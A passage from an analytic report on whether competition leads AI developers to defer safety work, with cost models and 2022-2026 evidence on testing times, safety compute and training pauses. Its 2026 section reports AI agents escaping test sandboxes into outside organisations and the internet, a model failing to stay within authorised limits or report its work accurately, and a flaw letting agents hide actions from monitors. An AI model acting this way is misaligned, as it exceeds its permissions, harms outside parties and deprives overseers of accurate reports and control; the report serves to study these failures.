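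General methods probably last longer than particular tests or filters. Thomas and colleagues found that a model's score on the most recent questions predicted its next yearly score with about a third less error than its average score over all past years. The scores will soon be out of date, but other testers can reuse the method of dating questions and giving more weight to recent ones. Developers can also use the same secure testing environment, or the same software for recording what AI agents do, with many models.

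Some tools make repeated testing cheaper. Suppose testing a model costs 10 units, and a developer can spend 20 on tools that lower this to 6. If it builds the tools before the first of ten models, it saves 40 in testing costs, twice the price of the tools. If it waits until only three models remain, it saves 12, which is less than the tools cost. So some spending that makes later tests cheaper is worthwhile only if it comes early.

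### Which safety work to do early

Safety work that is useful for only one model should wait until there is a version of that model advanced enough to make the work useful, and then start immediately. Developers should also budget for repeating this work, because one round of testing, however well funded, can't protect later models.

Lasting research, by contrast, is worth most early on when every model carries some danger. In the earlier five-period example with a discount factor of 0.95, research that never ages is worth 4.52 times as much in period one as work that protects only the first model. If results grow with the square root of spending, the best amount to spend grows with the square of the value of each result, so the developer should spend about 20 times as much on the lasting research.

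| Share of the research that goes out of date each period | Best spending in period one, relative to work that lasts one period |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 times |
| 10% | 14 times |
| 50% | 3.5 times |
| 100% | The same |

A developer that treated all its safety work like testing would use the last row for everything. It would spend only a twentieth of the best amount on research that never ages, even if it tested every model carefully. The developer would be underinvesting without any bad intent, and good test results could hide the shortfall for years.

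The table assumes that the danger is the same in every period and that spending on both kinds of work is equally productive. It also leaves out the income that early capability spending would have earned. If all the danger came in period five, the reasons for waiting given earlier would apply to lasting research too.

Developers also can't be sure which research will last. A method for detecting deception might work on today's models and fail on the next kind. But if it has a 50% chance of protecting all five models and a 50% chance of protecting only the first, its expected value is 2.76 times that of one-period work, and the developer should still spend about 7.6 times as much on it.

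## What developers have done, 2022 to 2026

If competition makes developers put off safety work, we would expect them to spend less time testing as rivals catch up and to give safety research fewer resources than they could. There is evidence of both, mostly at OpenAI. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training to work on safety, which a simple account of racing would not predict. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous current and former staff.

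### How long developers test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine the model. One tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI could take this time because no rival had released a comparable model, and GPT-4 remained the leading model for almost a year after its release.

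Outside testers worked over several months with snapshots of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. But people familiar with the process told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. These accounts can both be true because they concern different tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

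By April 2025 OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some had less than a week, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts.

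A shorter testing period can include just as much testing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Asked about the story by another reporter, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. Automation can plausibly get through a fixed list of questions in days instead of months, but it is less likely to replace open-ended probing, in which a tester notices something odd and follows it up. If a dangerous ability takes two months to find, as some did with GPT-4, automation would have to speed up the search almost ninefold to find it within a week.

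Shorter leads may explain part of the change. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about half as long as the model then held the lead. Leads now typically last about seven weeks, so the same proportion would give about three and a half weeks of testing. Later models reportedly got less than a week. The comparison is rough because it relies on one model from 2023 and an anonymous account of later ones.

Developers have also released some models without publishing a safety report at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card, the document that describes its safety tests, in August. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. It had described the initial release as experimental. A late report doesn't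 prove that testing was late, because a company can test a model properly and write up the results afterwards, but outsiders can't check until the report comes out.

The public record for 2026 models mostly gives dates rather than the number of days spent testing. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Less than four weeks later, it began giving the model to selected customers, in a limited launch described in The AZB's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out GPT-6 as AI Safety Concerns Grow*. OpenAI had been testing the model before 7 August and could keep testing it afterwards, so those weeks don't cover the full testing period. The gap between the end of training and the launch also becomes a poorer measure of developers' effort as they do more of their testing during training and internal use.

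### Compute and staff for safety research

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of July 2023 is the clearest public promise to invest in safety research early. The company gave the work to a new Superalignment team of about 25 people, which it disbanded ten months later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got far less through the company's quarterly compute budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, but this brief summary doesn't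 explain what total the percentage refers to.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI's compute grew as fast as the industry's, it was about 2.7 times as large in May 2024 as in July 2023. The table shows what each version of the pledge would have meant at that growth rate.

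| How OpenAI might have read the pledge | Share of July 2023 compute in the first year | Share of OpenAI's compute in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20% | 7.4% |
| 5 percent a year | 5% | 1.9% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | 0.4% to 0.7% |

The reported 1 to 2 percent could therefore be roughly what OpenAI's pledge required or only a small fraction of it, depending on how one reads the pledge and which total the figure is a percentage of. The last version in the table is a plan to defer safety research. OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year, so nobody can know whether it would have caught up by the fourth.

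The cause of the compute shortage is also uncertain. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure. But five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried unsuccessfully to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Office politics could have caused the shortage even if OpenAI had had no rivals, though another source said it had existed from the beginning.

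Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. That may be a sensible judgement about which research works, but it also shifts spending from research that could start at once to work that can't begin until a model exists. A developer that takes this approach will do more of its safety work late, even if its safety budget stays the same.

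OpenAI also lost many of the people who could have done the earlier kind of work. Fortune (2024) lists eight more people who left after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, told the magazine that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products.

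Anthropic measured the share of its research compute that went to safety work at about 6 percent, but only for the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure includes work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it considers the figure conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The labels behind the figure were a best effort, and Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a whole and doesn't assess it by individual workload.

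The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only. In early 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute didn't go to paying customers. If research used 73 percent, safety research received about 4.4 percent of all compute. The share would be lower if free users and internal use took some of the 73 percent. The 4.4 percent is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes for a developer racing at full speed.

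One week can't show a trend, and the longer series don't separate safety from capability. According to estimates Gan collects, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share spent on anything other than serving paying customers rose from at least 62 percent in 2025 to at least 73 percent in early 2026. Safety research could have grown or shrunk within any of these shares.

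Even a developer that published everything would have to decide what to count as safety. Monitoring, for example, adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the models that OpenAI monitors. Suppose a developer uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to run models that it monitors. At that rate, monitoring takes 6 more units, which is more than the 5 units for all safety research in Gan's scenario. Counting monitoring would more than double the developer's safety share without any new research.

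Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability work, because a company could otherwise relabel capability research as safety. They also treat work that needs very little compute as negligible. Ignoring low-compute work makes sense for limiting the speed of AI progress, but it is less useful for measuring safety effort, since a small team can do important safety research with few chips.

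Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports. Otherwise, a company could use unmonitored chips for work it had promised not to do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of such a report, in which 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, including safety, and 4 percent to filters that block misuse. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any company.

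### Pauses and policy changes in 2026

The events of 2026 show developers changing direction several times within a year.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind | Growing competition |
| August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest run | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra showed strong hacking abilities |
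| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within the limits that users set |
| November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI had tightened its safeguards |

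In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company wrote that these rules "implicitly" required it to pause training if capability got ahead of the necessary safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had removed this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

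That condition closely matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is unusually direct evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic does, because the company never had to choose between keeping the old pledge and keeping its place in the race.

*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by June, Anthropic was saying publicly that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially submitted a draft filing for its stock market listing. A self-interested firm can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, as in some of the models described earlier.

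In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then found early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in its rules. It stopped some training and paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any task that could run code or use tools with internet access. It gradually allowed these uses again after examining individual tasks. Meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

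OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work into the secured environments, while many other tasks stayed on hold. For those weeks, at least, it put safety ahead of capability. But the pause also stopped safety research, because that research often uses the same models and computers. A developer whose security is too weak for capability research may also be unable to study its models safely.

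OpenAI could have made some of its repairs sooner, because they didn't require a finished Astra model. It isolated untrusted code more strongly, removed permanent access rights that staff and programs didn't need, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These repairs count as deferred safety work if OpenAI knew they were needed and chose to wait, but its public statements don't establish what its managers knew before July.

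Other repairs depended on having capable models. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. People could probably have found some of the setup mistakes earlier. The software flaws better illustrate work that gets easier as models improve, because skilled people had used the same software for years without noticing them.

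At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. A month later it said that it had stopped external evaluations of hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge in February, but it still paused part of its training six months later, after the break-ins. This pause was narrower than the one its old policy described.

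OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases during training would move safety work earlier. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have mostly discussed safety cases as a condition for releasing a model. Under the proposal, a developer would have to pay for the evidence while the model is still changing. If rivals don't adopt the same rule, only the developer that follows it is delayed.

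In September, the company had to stop again after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days, cut off their internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That article and The Tribune describe the tests and repairs, but neither mentions a completed safety case.

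Rivals therefore had to wait 22 days to learn that OpenAI was training again. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms find it harder to hold back together when they can't see each other's progress. In this case, a rival that had paused because OpenAI had paused would have lost three weeks.

Outside reviewers found more weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

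OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The short gap could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, or that it skipped a version and spent most of the time on a stronger model.

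InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that it reaches the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version in ChatGPT reaches the same levels for both.

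OpenAI sold the model mainly on performance and price. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says near the top that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. OpenAI was still competing for customers despite its two training pauses, which together lasted less than four weeks. It released at least two generations of Astra between August and November.

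Developers became somewhat more open about their progress. In November OpenAI published its models' *log-perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but argued that shared safety standards were more urgent. Microsoft also published a figure, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's two pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning, so these figures wouldn't show whether a company had kept a promise to make a similar pause.

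Anthropic had not published comparable figures. thezvi thinks securities law may be the reason, because the company was in the quiet period after its stock market listing, when its statements can create legal risks. He also points out that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Caution before any harm

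Some release delays came before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and had started to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

With this decision, Anthropic gave up an early lead in a market that turned out to be enormous. The decision also shows that a developer that wants to avoid starting a race can still join one that is under way. Anthropic held the model back while a release would have sped up the race, and released it when others had already caught up.

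In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for further safety tests, after already delaying it by a month. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report based on TechCrunch, quotes Altman as saying that nobody can recall the weights after release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its own open model, Kimi K2, on the same day, so OpenAI was willing to wait while a competitor went ahead. OpenAI's head of research for the model also said the company wanted to be proud of it in every respect, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI released the model in August.

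An open-weight release is a special case because it is irreversible. A company can withdraw an ordinary model, improve its filters or limit its users after launch, so testing before release matters less. Even without competition, it would be sensible for developers to test more carefully when a mistake would be permanent. If that is what they do, the open-weight delay is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its main products.

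Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities. Gan takes this as evidence that developers already go slower to gain some safety. Investors have reason to believe the statement, since companies face legal liability for misleading claims in a prospectus. But Anthropic doesn't say in the filing how long the delays were or what it did with the compute in the meantime.

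The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly belongs here too. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests, before the public could use the model. But the problem concerned staying within authorised limits, which OpenAI's agents had already failed to do in July, so the company had a recent reason to take the result seriously.

### Why developers acted when they did

Competition explains several of these facts well. OpenAI's testing times fell as rivals caught up, and Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on having a lead. Gan takes Anthropic's filing to suggest that the company sells less compute than customers would buy and keeps more for research, partly to stay ahead of its rivals. If so, Anthropic is giving up current income to gain capability sooner.

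In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures, including the division of compute, would shift if developers coordinated on their pace. This comes close to admitting that a company without the same competitive pressure would spend differently. However, Anthropic doesn't say which figures would change or by how much, and it was campaigning for such coordination at the time.

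Competition is a weaker explanation for the open-weight delay and for OpenAI's decision to publish information that helps its rivals. Both decisions may still have served the company's interests. A developer that ships a harmful model can lose customers and invite regulation, and publishing progress may persuade rivals to slow down as well. Models of competition also allow for some spending on safety. They predict only that rivals will spend less on it than they would if they acted together.

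Some safety work was late because it had to follow capability. Nobody could measure Astra's hacking skills before some version of Astra existed, and OpenAI needed strong agents to find some of the holes in its sandboxes. Part of the shift towards testing in 2024 looks reasonable for the same reason. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute does not, because the team had people and ideas and its managers turned down its requests for more compute. This case fits the definition of deferral better than anything else on record, though it is unclear whether rivals were the reason.

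Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than competition or the need for stronger models. OpenAI acted within weeks of each breach, and Anthropic paused its riskier environments soon after disclosing its own. But incidents don't explain why the developers hadn't acted earlier.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to untangle. Suppose a breach would cost a developer 1,000 and better security would cost 50. Without rivals, the developer should improve its security as soon as it thinks the chance of a breach is above 5 percent. If the work would also delay its next model, and a rival would take 100 of its profits during the delay, the developer waits until it thinks the chance is above 15 percent.

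| Chance of a breach, as the developer estimates it beforehand | Without rivals | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Waits | Waits |
| 10% | Improves its security | Waits |
| 20% | Improves its security | Improves its security |

If a breach then raises the estimate to 30 percent, every developer that waited improves its security. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer waited because of its rivals or because it underestimated the danger. In OpenAI's case, telling which would require the estimates its managers made before July 2026, which aren't public. In this example, a developer can both learn from incidents and defer security because of competition, since competition raises the amount of evidence it needs before it acts.

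A proper test of competition's effect would compare developers that have rivals with similar developers that have none, but every frontier developer has rivals. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also lacks this comparison, because all of its participants raced against someone. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't help much, since they compete with each other and face many of the same pressures.

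The nearest substitute is to compare OpenAI in 2022, when it had a long lead, with OpenAI in 2025, when it didn't. It tested for less time in 2025, as the theory predicts. But by then it had also automated many tests, lost much of its senior safety staff, and gained a large business with release dates to meet. It had more experience of releasing models without a disaster, which might make any company less careful. With only two periods and so many changes between them, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from competition.

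The evidence is also uneven across companies. Outsiders hear about rushed tests when employees talk to journalists, and about delays when companies want credit for them or can't hide them. OpenAI has had many public disputes with its staff, so there is far more evidence about its failings than about those of Google, Meta or xAI. A company that announces little and whose employees don't talk to journalists could have cut its testing just as much without outsiders knowing.

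Coordination could eventually provide a better comparison, but the prospects were poor in September 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could pace themselves, while President Trump rejected new rules. If developers agreed on a common pace, and auditors had already been measuring their compute for a year or so, researchers could check whether safety shares rose when the pressure to race fell. They might find that Anthropic was wrong to expect its own figures to shift.
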